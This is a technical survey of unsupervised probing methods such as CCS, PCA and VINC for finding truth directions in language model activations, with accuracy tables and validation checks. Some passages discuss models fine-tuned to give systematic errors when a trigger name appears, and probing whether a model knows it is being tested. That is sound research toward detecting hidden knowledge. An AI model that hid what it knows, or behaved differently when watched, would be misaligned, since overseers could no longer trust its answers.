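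In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues scored each test set under both assignments of "true" and "false" to the probe's outputs and reported the higher accuracy. This uses the test labels, but only to choose between the two assignments. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (Scoville, Gao and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls the approach semi-supervised.

Taking the better of the two scores has little effect on a probe that is 90% accurate, since its reversed version, at 10%, is clearly the wrong one. It inflates the accuracy of weak probes more, because the result can't fall below 50%. Even coin flips on 400 test questions would average about 52%. Random probes can gain considerably more than coin flips, because their errors on different questions are correlated.

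*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) continues the practice, reporting CCS with the better sign and at the best layer. Even with this help, CCS scored 67% on the school maths problems of GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and 53% on the Alpaca dataset. The paper's own unsupervised method scored 77%, 91% and 68%. *OpenHalDet* instead chooses the sign using labelled training examples, which at least avoids using the test labels.

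A handful of labels is usually enough to determine the probe's sign. If a probe is right on 71% of questions once it has the correct sign, then taking the majority result over 21 independent labeled questions gives that sign about 98% of the time. The questions can be easy, as long as the same end of the direction means "true" for hard questions too. This takes far fewer labels than training a probe from scratch, but it means the method still needs some labels.

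### Fixing the sign with "and"

Burns and colleagues also propose using statements joined by "and" to find the sign without labels. One false part makes such a statement false, but one true part isn't enough to make it true. Negation can't reveal the sign because it treats true and false symmetrically, turning each into the other.

Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" in one group and "Paris is in Spain" in the other. If the probe groups statements by truth, exactly one of these is true, but the grouping alone doesn't show which. "Cats are mammals and Paris is in Spain" must then be false, so whichever group it falls into is the "false" group. Joining the statements with "or" gives a true statement, which should fall into the other group.

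The probe could easily put one such sentence in the wrong group, so it would be safer to build many and take a majority vote. If the probe puts each conjunction in the right group 60% of the time and the errors are independent, a vote over 101 of them gives the wrong sign about 2% of the time. Voting doesn't help if the probe responds to the word "and" itself, since the errors would then all go the same way.

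All the conjunctions in this test are false, so the correct answer is always "No". Centring them on their own averages would remove information about truth along with information about the answer word, as it does in any set where all the answers are the same. To avoid this, one could reuse the averages from the original training pairs, or pool the conjunctions with an equal number of "or" sentences, which are all true.

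Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023) implement the proposal in their workshop paper *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, using the logic of conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. They also investigate why CCS does poorly on autoregressive models, which predict text one token at a time. They improved its performance on these models, replicating earlier work by Belrose and Mallen.

The method's reliability depends on how well a probe fitted to simple statements handles compound ones. The post *CCS on Compound Sentences* tests this on Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B with answers from TruthfulQA. Probes trained on single answers classified conjunctions with about 75% accuracy in both models, against 57% to 58% for random probes. Their accuracy on disjunctions was 64% and 61%, against 56% and 55% for random probes. Supervised probes trained on each type of sentence reached about 97%, so the activations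 did contain the information needed to classify compound sentences.

This is indirect evidence for using "and" rather than "or" to find the sign. Half of the conjunctions in the experiment were true, but the sign test uses only conjunctions with one true part and one false part. These may be harder to classify than those whose parts are both true or both false. The post attributes the poor results on disjunctions to the ambiguity of "or", which can mean "one or both" or "one but not both". If this ambiguity is the only cause, disjunctions could do better in the sign test, because a disjunction with exactly one true part is true on either reading.

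Scoville and colleagues propose a different way to avoid labels. Before the unsupervised training, they briefly train the probe on the activations of the two answer labels by themselves, with a target of 1 for the positive label and 0 for the negative one. This gives the probes a common starting orientation, though it occasionally fails, and too much of this initial training slowly reduces accuracy. They use nonlinear probes and a different loss, so the result may not carry over to ordinary CCS. The procedure also bases the probe's sign on the meaning of a label such as "positive", which needn't match whether the text containing the label is true.

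### Accuracy in the 2022 experiments

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models released between 2019 and 2021. Their ten datasets cover sentiment, news and encyclopedia topics, inference between sentences, story completion, reading comprehension and physical common sense. They compared CCS with two other ways of answering the questions.

The first comparison, zero-shot prompting, takes the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. Many models favour one answer word regardless of the question, so Burns and colleagues shifted the threshold until each answer came up half the time. This calibration raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. RoBERTa and DeBERTa can't answer prompts this way without further training, so Burns and colleagues first trained both on a separate inference dataset. The second comparison, logistic regression on the same activations with labels, serves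 as a ceiling for what a linear probe can extract.

The accuracies below are percentages, averaged over all datasets and prompts:

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised logistic regression | CCS minus zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 | −2.2 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 | +2.2 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 | +5.7 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 | +12.7 |
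| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 | +1.7 |
| **Mean of these five** | **67.2** | **71.2** | **83.7** | **+4.0** |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 | −12.9 |

The mean excludes T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, which inflates its zero-shot score. T0's activations contain enough information for a supervised probe to reach 90.5%, but CCS scored 13 points lower. Training one CCS probe on all the datasets together raised the T0 score to 84.8%, but raised the mean of the other five models by only 0.3 points.

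Most of the four-point average gain comes from T5. Without it, the average gain over the other four models is just under two points. T5 and GPT-J, which gained the most, were also the models whose own answers were closest to chance. This is consistent with the idea that activations contain knowledge that the outputs don't express, but five models are too few to establish the pattern. The evaluation also favored CCS by using the test labels to choose its sign, which matters most for scores close to 50%, such as those on GPT-J.

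CCS was less sensitive to prompt wording than calibrated zero-shot, with an average standard deviation in accuracy across prompts of 3.2 points against 6.1. It also transferred fairly well between datasets and kept its accuracy when a misleading prefix lowered UnifiedQA's. But supervised probes on the same activations were 12.5 points more accurate on average, so CCS often missed a more accurate direction.

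Burns and colleagues also tested how few pairs CCS needs. They trained it on 1, 2, 4 and successively larger numbers of pairs, drew 32 random samples of each size, and tested each probe on all the prompts for its dataset. Accuracy improved with more pairs, but it was often good with very few and sometimes with just one. Results from a single pair varied widely between datasets. They took the good accuracy with few pairs, together with the success of PCA on the same activations, as a sign that truth is a prominent feature.

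A single pair can work because training changes w mainly along that pair's own activations. If truth accounts for much of the difference between a question's two texts, the difference between their activations points partly in the right direction. But the experiment used more information than one pair contains. For each model and dataset, Burns and colleagues trained on the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy, which they needed labels to identify. Centring also needs more than one pair, because a single activation minus its own average is zero. The averages must therefore have come from a larger set of unlabelled questions.

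## Simpler ways to find the direction, and what the consistency term adds

CCS searches for its direction from random starts, whereas PCA directly computes the direction along which the paired differences vary most. PCA's objective has no explicit term for negation or probability, but its direction can be used to answer questions almost as accurately as the one CCS finds. One reason is that maximizing the variance of the differences already favors consistency, as a line of algebra shows.

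### The consistency hidden in PCA

Pick any direction in activation space. Let X be the position of a question's "Yes" text along that direction and Y the position of its "No" text, both after centring. Across all the questions, the variance of the difference is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is the average of X times Y. It is positive if the two texts in a pair tend to lie on the same side of zero and negative if they tend to lie on opposite sides.

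PCA chooses the direction with the largest left-hand side, and therefore the largest right-hand side. Nora Belrose and colleagues at EleutherAI pointed out that the two variances on the right reward directions along which the texts lie far from zero, much as the confidence loss does. They also noted that the covariance term rewards directions along which one text of a pair is high when the other is low, much as the consistency loss does.

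Suppose a model encodes several features as +1 or −1. For truth, the two texts of a pair always have opposite values, so the covariance is −1 and the total is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. For the topic of the question, both texts have the same value, so the covariance is 1 and the total is 0. Other features, such as the length of two different candidate answers, vary independently in the two texts, so their covariance is 0 and their total is 2. PCA therefore returns the truth direction when all the features are equally strong. But if the model encodes length as +2 or −2, its total is 4 + 4 = 8, and PCA returns the length direction instead.

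A few extreme pairs can influence PCA more than CCS, because the logistic function in CCS flattens out at large values. If a probe's weights have length 1, moving a text from 5 to 10 along the probe's direction raises its output only from 0.993 to 0.99995, but quadruples the text's contribution to the variance, which PCA maximizes.

### How much of the work the pairs do

Burns and colleagues tested PCA and a second shortcut alongside CCS. The second, bimodal salience search, looks for a direction along which the paired differences form two tight groups, one on each side of zero. It minimises

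(variance within the negative group + variance within the positive group) / total variance

Stretching a direction doesn't change this ratio. Burns and colleagues wanted that property because a network could stretch a direction in one layer and shrink it again in the next without behaving differently, so a direction's variance alone is a questionable guide to its importance.

In the 2022 version of the CCS paper, PCA averaged 69.2% accuracy and bimodal salience search 69.8%, against 71.2% for CCS. A later version gives 70.1% and 70.2% for the two simpler methods and the same 71.2% for CCS. In both versions, the simpler methods reached at least 97% of the accuracy of CCS.

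This suggests that the contrast pairs matter more than the method used to find the direction. If truth is the largest difference left after centring, almost any sensible method will find it. Fry and colleagues reached the same conclusion by comparing several loss functions, and Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA largely agree.

CCS had some advantages over PCA in the 2022 figures. It scored 1.8 to 4.8 points higher on four of the five models in the average, and 2.5 points lower on the fifth, RoBERTa. Its accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points against 4.7 for PCA. On T0, which the average leaves out, CCS scored 77.6% and PCA 58.9%. The number b, which CCS has and PCA lacks, can't explain these gaps by moving the threshold, because it cancels when CCS compares the two texts of a pair.

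These results show that the CCS loss isn't necessary, but they don't show whether consistency is, because PCA on differences has a consistency term of its own. Testing whether consistency matters requires changing its weight and measuring the effect on accuracy.

### Changing the weight on consistency

Fry and colleagues built a loss with an adjustable weight. For each pair they take the displacement φ̃⁺ − φ̃⁻ and the sum φ̃⁺ + φ̃⁻, which is twice the midpoint between the two activations. Along a direction of length 1, they call the mean square of the displacements σ_d² and that of the sums σ_m². Their midpoint-displacement loss is

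L = λσ_m² − (1 − λ)σ_d²

where λ lies between 0 and 1. A low loss requires the two texts of each pair to lie far apart, with their midpoint close to zero. At λ = 0 the midpoint doesn't count and the loss is the same as that of PCA.

Writing the loss in terms of X and Y makes the role of λ clearer:

L = (2λ − 1)[Var(X) + Var(Y)] + 2Cov(X, Y)

λ affects the weight on the variance but not the weight on the covariance. Higher variance lowers the loss when λ is below ½, has no effect at ½, and raises the loss above ½.

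Fry and colleagues searched for the λ that gave directions most like those of CCS, using UnifiedQA, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo on five datasets. The best λ was always at least 0.9, and usually around 0.98. These directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with CCS directions, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. For PCA directions, the similarity was only 0.17. Even CCS probes from different random starts had an average similarity of 0.78 with one another.

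At λ = 0.98, a direction scores better than one along which nothing varies only if σ_d² is more than 49 times σ_m². CCS therefore seems to require a very small midpoint relative to the displacement, whereas PCA requires only a large displacement. The two methods can find quite different directions that still give similar answers to questions.

A closer match to CCS did not mean higher accuracy. Fry and colleagues also chose λ for accuracy on labelled training examples, and the best value was often 0 or close to it. Average test accuracies over the five datasets were:

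| Activations | CCS | PCA | Midpoint-displacement, λ chosen for accuracy | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder | 68.6 | 73.8 | 74.1 | 88.4 |
| UnifiedQA decoder | 83.1 | 75.3 | 81.8 | 91.4 |
| DeBERTa | 77.4 | 86.1 | 87.4 | 91.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 55.1 | 57.4 | 59.0 | 75.8 |
| **Average** | **71.1** | **73.1** | **75.6** | **86.7** |

PCA scores two points higher than CCS here, whereas Burns and colleagues found it two points lower. Both averages hide large differences on individual datasets. On news topics in DeBERTa, CCS was at chance and PCA scored 82.5%. On Amazon reviews in the UnifiedQA decoder, CCS scored 94% and PCA 76.8%. Neither weighting is better everywhere, and the best λ seems to depend on the data. Choosing λ to improve accuracy also requires labels, and with labels the supervised probes reach higher accuracy.

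### Adding paraphrases and labels

EleutherAI extended PCA in another way. Its method, VINC-S, stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. It scores a direction w by

α · variance + β · invariance + γ · negative covariance + δ · supervision

and someone has to choose the four weights. The variance and negative covariance are the two parts of the PCA formula, calculated on activations averaged over several paraphrases of each text. Invariance is the variance among paraphrases of the same text with a minus sign in front, so it penalises directions that respond to wording. Supervision rewards separation between the average true and the average false activation, if some labels are available. PCA is the special case with α = γ and the other two weights at zero.

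Each term is a quadratic function of w, so their weighted sum has the form wᵀAw for some symmetric matrix A. An eigenvector of A is a vector that A simply multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. The best w is the eigenvector with the highest eigenvalue, which standard software finds exactly. Its sign is still arbitrary, and EleutherAI used labelled examples to set it.

For this hard test, EleutherAI used models fine-tuned on 12 tasks to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer truthfully when it contained "Alice". They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on harder questions with Bob. Averaged over all layers, with a uniform prompt template, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for the supervision term alone and 0.611 for PCA.

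All the best settings included the variance term and left out negation consistency. EleutherAI found that, averaged over layers, the consistency term was harmful and the variance term was useful, although they had originally suspected that variance had no principled justification. At the earliest informative layer, the terms' weights made little difference as long as variance was included. Paraphrase invariance helped slightly at most.

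These results don't establish that consistency hurts in general. The effects were small, and the contrast pairs put the activations at a token position that the fine-tuning hadn't covered. Every probe's final score was also the score of the "Yes" text minus that of the "No" text. This subtraction cancels whatever the two texts share, so a consistency term in training may have had little left to remove. EleutherAI describe the project's empirical side as largely unsuccessful because no variant generalised predictably better than the others.

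*CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python package that fits a probe at each layer of a model and trains a supervised probe for comparison. Its default method is VINC, in the version without supervision. It also offers the original CCS and a revised version with a faster optimiser, L-BFGS, and a learned rescaling of the outputs intended to deal with the sign problem. Given EleutherAI's own results, VINC is the default more for its speed and convenience than for its accuracy.

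### Consistency relative to variance

Schouten and Bloem approached the same question by removing parts of the CCS loss. Accuracy dropped sharply with the consistency loss alone, as described earlier, but it hardly fell with the confidence loss alone:

| Dataset | Full CCS | Confidence loss only | Consistency loss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish vocabulary | 99 | 96 | 64 |
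| Cities | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

These are averages over random starts at layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. Schouten and Bloem's probes had no bias term b, and centred activations average zero along every direction, so a probe couldn't satisfy the confidence loss by giving every text an output near 0. It could become confident only by finding a direction along which the texts spread out on both sides of zero. On the film reviews, the directions found with the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the direction of greatest variance.

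The consistency loss added six points on film reviews, three on Spanish vocabulary and almost nothing on the other datasets. It also reduced the standard deviation across starts on film reviews and Spanish vocabulary from 8 or 9 points to less than half a point.

Schouten and Bloem concluded that consistency is useful only when one judges it against how much the activations vary. They turned this into a calculation with an exact solution:

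1. A probe without b outputs σ(θ · x), where θ is its direction. Since 1 − σ(a) = σ(−a), the two outputs of a pair sum to one exactly when θ · x⁺ = −θ · x⁻, which means θ · (x⁺ + x⁻) = 0.
2. Real pairs miss this by varying amounts. With X = θ · x⁺ and Y = θ · x⁻, the variance Var(X + Y) measures the size of the miss.
3. Var(X + Y) is also small along any direction where the activations barely vary, so one compares it with the total variance, Var(X) + Var(Y).
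4. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 2Cov(X, Y). The most consistent direction is therefore the one with the most negative covariance.
5. To check all directions at once, put the centred "Yes" activations in a table X⁺ and the "No" activations in a table X⁻, with one row per question. Then calculate the eigenvectors of (X⁺)ᵀX⁻ + (X⁻)ᵀX⁺ and take the one with the most negative eigenvalue.

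Starting from the differences x⁺ − x⁻ instead of the sums gives the same directions in the opposite order. The result is PCA with the variance terms removed, which is equivalent to Fry and colleagues' loss at λ = ½.

Schouten and Bloem also tried dividing in step 4 instead of subtracting. The ratio of Var(X + Y) to Var(X) + Var(Y) is 0 for a perfectly consistent direction, 1 if the values for the two texts are unrelated, and 2 if they always coincide. To see how the choices can differ, suppose the model encodes answer length as ±2, independently in the two texts, and truth as ±1, with opposite values in 95% of pairs. It also encodes a third, faint feature as ±0.1, always with opposite values.

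| Feature | Var(X) + Var(Y) | PCA: Var(X − Y), highest wins | Difference: 2Cov(X, Y), lowest wins | Ratio, lowest wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 8 | **8** | 0 | 1 |
| Truth | 2 | 3.8 | **−1.8** | 0.1 |
| Faint feature | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.02 | **0** |

PCA picks the feature with the most variance, while the ratio picks the most consistent feature, however weak it is. The difference takes both strength and consistency into account, which works in this example, but it would still miss the truth direction if another feature were both consistent and strong.

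### Results on nine datasets

Schouten and Bloem compared these methods with CCS, again at layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, running CCS from 30 random starts on each dataset. "Difference" is the subtraction version of their method. The three CCS figures are the lowest, median and highest accuracy across the starts.

| Dataset | CCS, answer token | PCA | Difference | CCS, full stop | PCA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
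| Number comparisons | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 / 92 / 92 | 56 | 93 |
| Spanish vocabulary | 99 / 99 / 99 | 98 | 98 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities | 99 / 99 / 99 | 99 | 99 | 98 / 98 / 99 | 51 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 / 94 / 94 | 94 | 94 | 92 / 93 / 93 | 53 | 93 |
| IMDB film reviews | 86 / 87 / 88 | 87 | 87 | 87 / 88 / 89 | 87 | 89 |
| EntailmentBank | 84 / 86 / 87 | 82 | 84 | 48 / 93 / 94 | 86 | 89 |
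| SNLI | 49 / 86 / 90 | 77 | 82 | 81 / 85 / 93 | 81 | 87 |
| COPA | 51 / 55 / 68 | 54 | 53 | 47 / 47 / 52 | 49 | 48 |
| RTE | 46 / 50 / 61 | 49 | 50 | 45 / 57 / 68 | 58 | 58 |

The difference method matches CCS to within about a percentage point when CCS gives the same accuracy from every random start, and falls between CCS's worst and best runs when CCS's accuracy varies. The exact solution therefore removes the dependence on the random start without raising accuracy. The ratio version does about as well, except on SNLI at the answer token, where it scores 73%.

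The EntailmentBank figures deserve some caution. The lowest CCS run scored 84%, but elsewhere the paper reports a CCS average of 79% at the answer token, so the two results must come from different runs or test sets.

PCA also fails at the full stop on number comparisons and Amazon reviews, as it did on the city statements. On Amazon reviews, the direction with the second-greatest variance scored 92%, and on number comparisons the first to reach 94% was the fourth. The difference method found the right direction first in both cases, because it doesn't reward variance itself. This is the clearest evidence that an explicit consistency term can help.

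The direction that separates true from false activations can differ from the direction along which pushing an activation changes the model's answer. The two coincide if other features lie at right angles to truth, but can differ if they don't, as in Marks and Tegmark's experiments, where two probes with similar accuracy had very different effects on the model. Schouten and Bloem had hoped that sums would give the first kind of direction and differences the second, but algebraically both must give the same direction, so neither version can distinguish the two kinds.

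### Eigenvalues as a check on the pairs

An eigenvalue calculation returns a set of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how consistent it is. If the pairs isolate a single feature, one eigenvalue should stand out. One did for Amazon reviews, but for SNLI the eigenvalues declined gradually, which suggests that the two texts in a pair differ in several ways. In general, Schouten and Bloem saw flatter eigenvalues on the datasets where CCS was unreliable. Checking for a dominant eigenvalue needs no labels, so one can do it on questions whose answers nobody knows. But a dominant eigenvalue only shows that the pairs share one main contrast, which may not be truth.

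COPA is an example of what can go wrong. The task is to choose which of two options is the more likely cause or effect of a short event. CCS was usually close to chance at the answer token, but its best run reached 68%, so the model evidently had some of the relevant information. Two eigenvalues stood out from the rest.

Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme values along the first direction and found that it tracked sentiment, with unpleasant options at one end and pleasant ones at the other. For "The host served dinner to his guests", the option "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. For a scientist conducting an experiment, "She fabricated her data" scored 3.9 and "She validated her theory" scored −2.9. When the event was pushing the gas pedal, both options scored close to zero.

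Sentiment satisfies the consistency requirement on COPA because many of its questions contrast a pleasant option with an unpleasant one. Centring can't remove sentiment if either option can come first. The second direction, which had a smaller eigenvalue, predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy.

PCA would have worked nearly as well for this diagnosis. Its second direction on COPA scored 71%. In both cases, finding that the second direction was the useful one required labels, and choosing a direction after seeing its score makes it look slightly better than it is. The same calculation can also separate truth from polarity when two features are deliberately varied.

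### Choosing a method

PCA at the answer token is a sensible first method. It takes one calculation, has no settings to tune, and scored within a point of CCS on Schouten and Bloem's five easiest datasets. It is worth keeping the first five or so directions, not just the first, and reading the examples at the extremes of each.

The difference method is a better default when the activations come from a later token or when the two texts differ in more than the answer. It takes no more compute. If PCA and the difference method disagree on many questions, a strong feature other than truth is probably present, and the eigenvalues may show whether there are several strong contrasts.

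CCS is still useful for comparison with published results, and it can find a direction that both shortcuts miss, as its best runs on COPA and RTE did. But without labels, one can't tell which runs are best unless the loss happens to distinguish them, so it is better to report the spread of results over many starts.

Having labels affects the choice of method more than any of these refinements. A handful of labels can fix the sign and help pick among the top few directions. Fry and colleagues used hundreds of labels to choose λ. Anyone with that many could train a supervised probe instead, provided the labels are reliable for the kind of question that matters.

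### From yes–no questions to rankings

*Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) adapts CCS to questions about order, such as which countries are larger than others. The simplest version pairs a question like "Is China larger than Canada?" with the answers "Yes" and "No" and leaves the CCS loss unchanged. Ranking eight items gives 28 such comparisons, so a single task can supply enough pairs for training. But the probe's answers may not form a consistent ranking, since it could place China above Canada, Canada above Brazil and Brazil above China.

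It is cheaper to give the model one text per item, such as "The size of China is", followed by a blank, and to let the probe assign each item a score. The loss then compares the scores. One version asks only that any two items differ by at least a margin m, in either order:

min( max(0, s_A − s_B + m), max(0, s_B − s_A + m) )

With a margin of m = 0.2, scores of 0.7 and 0.4 give a loss of zero, while scores of 0.50 and 0.45 give a loss of 0.15. Another version uses three items and requires the third to be closer to either one of the first two than to the other, by at least the margin.

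These losses rely heavily on the prompt to determine which direction is found. Once every item has a single score, "A above B" and "B above A" are automatically opposites, so any direction that spaces the items out enough has zero margin loss, whether it encodes size or distance from the equator. Asking about size is meant to make size the direction along which the activations spread out most.

A third version is closer to the sum-to-one rule. With four items, the probe gives each item four scores. An item in third place should get 1, 1, 1, 0. If every place has exactly one item, the items' first scores sum to 4, their second scores to 3, their third scores to 2 and their fourth scores to 1. The consistency term penalises departures from these sums, and the confidence term pushes each score towards 0 or 1.

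Stoehr and colleagues tested the methods on six datasets, three about facts and three about information in the prompt. With small versions of DeBERTa and GPT-2 (100 and 124 million parameters), the probes ranked items more accurately than prompting did, and the three-item loss was best on average. With MPT-7B (seven billion parameters), probing did at least as well as prompting. As with truth directions, the method can't determine which end of the direction is the top.

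## Checking a fitted probe against random baselines and held-out pairs

Gradient descent returns a direction for any set of activations, even one that contains no information about truth. A fitted probe therefore needs checking before anyone relies on its answers. In the order to run them, the main checks are:

| Check | Needs labels? | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency on held-out pairs | No | The average loss is above 0.20, or many pairs get two high or two low outputs |
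| Untrained random probes | Yes | Random probes with the same choice of sign and layer are about as accurate |
| Supervised ceiling | Yes | The supervised probe is near chance, or CCS is far below it |
| Several random starts | No | Runs with similar losses give different answers |
| Uniqueness of the direction | No | A second probe at right angles to the first fits equally well but answers the target questions differently |

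Roger ran versions of all five on two models from the original CCS experiments: the 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA, where he read the last layer of the encoder, and GPT-J, a model trained only to predict the next token. He ran each experiment with ten random seeds. He used only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy, so his results describe fairly favourable conditions for CCS.

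The label-free checks matter most when nobody has labels for the real task, which is the situation CCS is meant for. Canavan and colleagues warn that an inadequate method can then go unnoticed until it fails catastrophically.

### Consistency on new pairs

A low training loss is weak evidence that a probe has found a truth direction, because the probe often has more weights than training texts. A 60% training split of COPA's 500 questions contains 300 questions, or 600 texts in a single prompt format, while UnifiedQA's activations have 1,024 dimensions. A linear probe with that many weights can give the training texts almost any outputs, including perfectly consistent ones that match an arbitrary answer key. Adding prompt formats gives more texts, but they reword the same questions, so all versions of a question should go on the same side of the split.

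The CCS paper illustrates the method with a histogram of the averaged "Yes" probabilities on COPA. Roger learned from Burns that the histogram showed training questions, and a later version of the paper says so. When Roger drew the same histogram for test questions, he found a bump around 0.5. The probe often gave the "Yes" and "No" texts two high outputs or two low ones. The method averages the "Yes" output with one minus the "No" output, so the result was near 0.5 even when neither output was.

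Suppose a probe gives 0.95 to the "Yes" text and 0.90 to the "No" text. The averaged probability of "Yes" is ½ (0.95 + 0.10) = 0.525, and the loss is 0.85² + 0.90² = 1.53. If it instead gives 0.10 and 0.05, the average is still 0.525 but the loss is 0.73. The answer is "Yes" in both cases, and it may well be right. But if a tenth of the pairs look like the first example, a tenth look like the second, and the rest get a consistent 0.95 and 0.05, the average loss is 0.23, which is worse than the 0.20 of a probe that gives every text 0.4.

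Roger found that the test loss was sometimes above 0.20. Accuracy stayed high because the probe was usually more confident in the right text than in the wrong one. He concluded that CCS succeeds by finding information relevant to truth in the activations, and that its outputs often don't behave like the probabilities of opposite claims. He advises using more data or stronger regularisation than the original paper did.

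In a reply to Roger's post, Burns argued that the gap between training and test loss isn't very important for an unsupervised method, because you can always add the questions you want answered to the training set. This supports using CCS to find accurate clusters of answers, but it doesn't help with checking them, since a low loss on those questions could then come from overfitting. Holding back some of the target questions and measuring the loss on those is safer and still requires no labels.

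### Untrained probes

People usually compare a probe's accuracy with 50%, the score for guessing on balanced questions. Roger measured the accuracy of CCS probes with their random initial weights, before any training. They averaged 75% on some of the easy datasets.

Random probes score above 50% partly because the CCS evaluation scores each probe with both signs on the test set and keeps the better result. A random direction is as likely to point towards "false" as towards "true", so random probes would average 50% without this correction. If half of them score 75% and the other half score 25%, flipping the sign of the second half brings them all to 75%.

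The sign can only help that much if truth is a prominent feature of the activations. Suppose truth moves each paired difference by a fixed vector, forwards if the answer is "Yes" and backwards if it is "No", and everything else is noise spread over many dimensions. The average accuracy of random probes with the better sign is then roughly

½ + arctan(r) / π

where r² is the variance due to truth divided by the total variance due to everything else. An average of 75% corresponds to r = 1, so truth would have to account for half of all the variance in the differences. If it accounted for 1%, random probes would average only 53%. The random baseline is therefore also a rough measure of how well the contrast pairs isolate truth, or something that coincides with it.

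Burns took the 75% accuracy as further evidence that accurate directions can be prominent. He wasn't surprised by it in UnifiedQA, which was trained to answer questions, or on easy datasets such as film reviews, but he doubted that it would hold for most models and datasets. He also objected to Roger's description of CCS as better than random "but not by a huge margin", because going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate from 25% to 5%. He agreed that future work should report the random baseline.

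Random directions do much worse in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), where the feature is whether a model is processing a test or an ordinary conversation. Over ten seeds and six models, random directions had an AUROC close to 0.5 at every layer, and the scores stayed in a narrow band. The narrow band is more informative than the average, because random directions with no correction for sign would average 0.5 even if each one scored either 0.75 or 0.25. The result also comes from individual texts, and using contrast pairs would remove some of the other variation.

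A fair comparison gives random probes every advantage that the trained probe gets. Canavan and colleagues chose the sign with the higher AUROC for both their random probes and their unsupervised ones, and did the same for supervised probes whose training examples all belonged to one class. Random probes should also get the same choice of layer. With both choices, an untrained probe might match the 53% that CCS scored on Alpaca in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Random probes take almost no compute, so it is easy to test several hundred and report how many do better than CCS.

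### The supervised ceiling

Burns and colleagues note that CCS can work only if a supervised probe on the same activations would be accurate. This requires the model to be able to judge the text and to do so while processing it. If a supervised probe scores close to chance on held-out pairs, the layer, token and prompt should be changed first, because a different unsupervised loss is unlikely to help. If the supervised probe does well but CCS does badly, CCS has found the wrong direction.

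The random baseline and the ceiling together make an accuracy figure easier to interpret. For example, if random probes average 75% and a supervised probe reaches 95%, then a CCS probe at 85% is halfway between them. Measured from 50%, it would seem to be more than three quarters of the way to the supervised probe.

A supervised probe's high score could be an artefact if the probe were flexible enough to build a truth classifier out of arbitrary numbers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tests this on statements about animals, using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. All four kinds of probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 with the trained model, but only 0.50 to 0.58 when random weights replaced the model's own. So on this dataset, the probes depend on something the model learned in training.

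Roger's experiments with suffixes show how a supervised ceiling, here logistic regression, helps to locate a failure. He added words after the answer so that the probe no longer read the answer token. He reasoned that a feature for truth should still be detectable a few tokens later. In UnifiedQA, the suffixes made no difference to accuracy. In GPT-J, a full stop made no difference either, but "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made CCS much worse at the last layer. Logistic regression on the same activations did as well as before, so the information was still there.

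CCS did better on GPT-J with these suffixes when Roger read the activations eight layers earlier. He tentatively suggests that GPT-J builds up abstract features in its middle layers and drops them near the end if they don't help to predict the next token. If so, the most prominent features at the last layer after "Mark for this question:" would concern the mark to come. He notes that this doesn't explain why logistic regression still works on the last layer. Truth may remain there as a minor feature that a supervised probe can find but CCS can't. For models like GPT-J, he recommends using intermediate layers instead of only the last one.

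### Several random starts

On some datasets, such as SNLI in Schouten and Bloem's experiments, the probe's accuracy depends heavily on its random initialization. Flat eigenvalues can be a warning sign of this.

One way to measure stability is to compare the directions found by different runs. On datasets where the probes were accurate, Roger found that ten runs gave roughly the same direction. He regards a cosine similarity of 0.4 as quite high. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.03 in absolute value, so 0.4 is far above chance. But it corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees, so two probes can still disagree considerably.

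A more informative check is to reverse any run that mostly contradicts the others and then compare the runs' answers. If two runs agree on a share a of the questions, one of them must be wrong wherever they disagree, so their average accuracy can be at most (1 + a)/2. For example, two runs that agree on 60% of the questions can have an average accuracy of at most 80%. Calculating this limit requires no labels. High agreement doesn't show that the runs are right, since they may all have converged on the same distractor.

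### Twenty probes at right angles

Even if every run finds nearly the same direction, other directions may work just as well. To look for them, Roger used a procedure called recursive CCS, an idea he credits to Nora Belrose:

1. Fit a CCS probe in the usual way.
2. Fit another, requiring its direction to be at right angles to the first.
3. Continue, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones.

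He did this 20 times. When he trained on all the datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds, especially on UnifiedQA, where the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%.

Roger concluded that it may be hard to tell which direction represents a model's beliefs. In earlier experiments, which he didn't include in the post, he had found that combinations of the probes often work well too. If each of the 20 probes can be either in or out, there are about a million combinations, and choosing one takes 20 bits of information. Burns had suggested that a few more bits would be enough, because a model would have only a few truth-like features to choose among.

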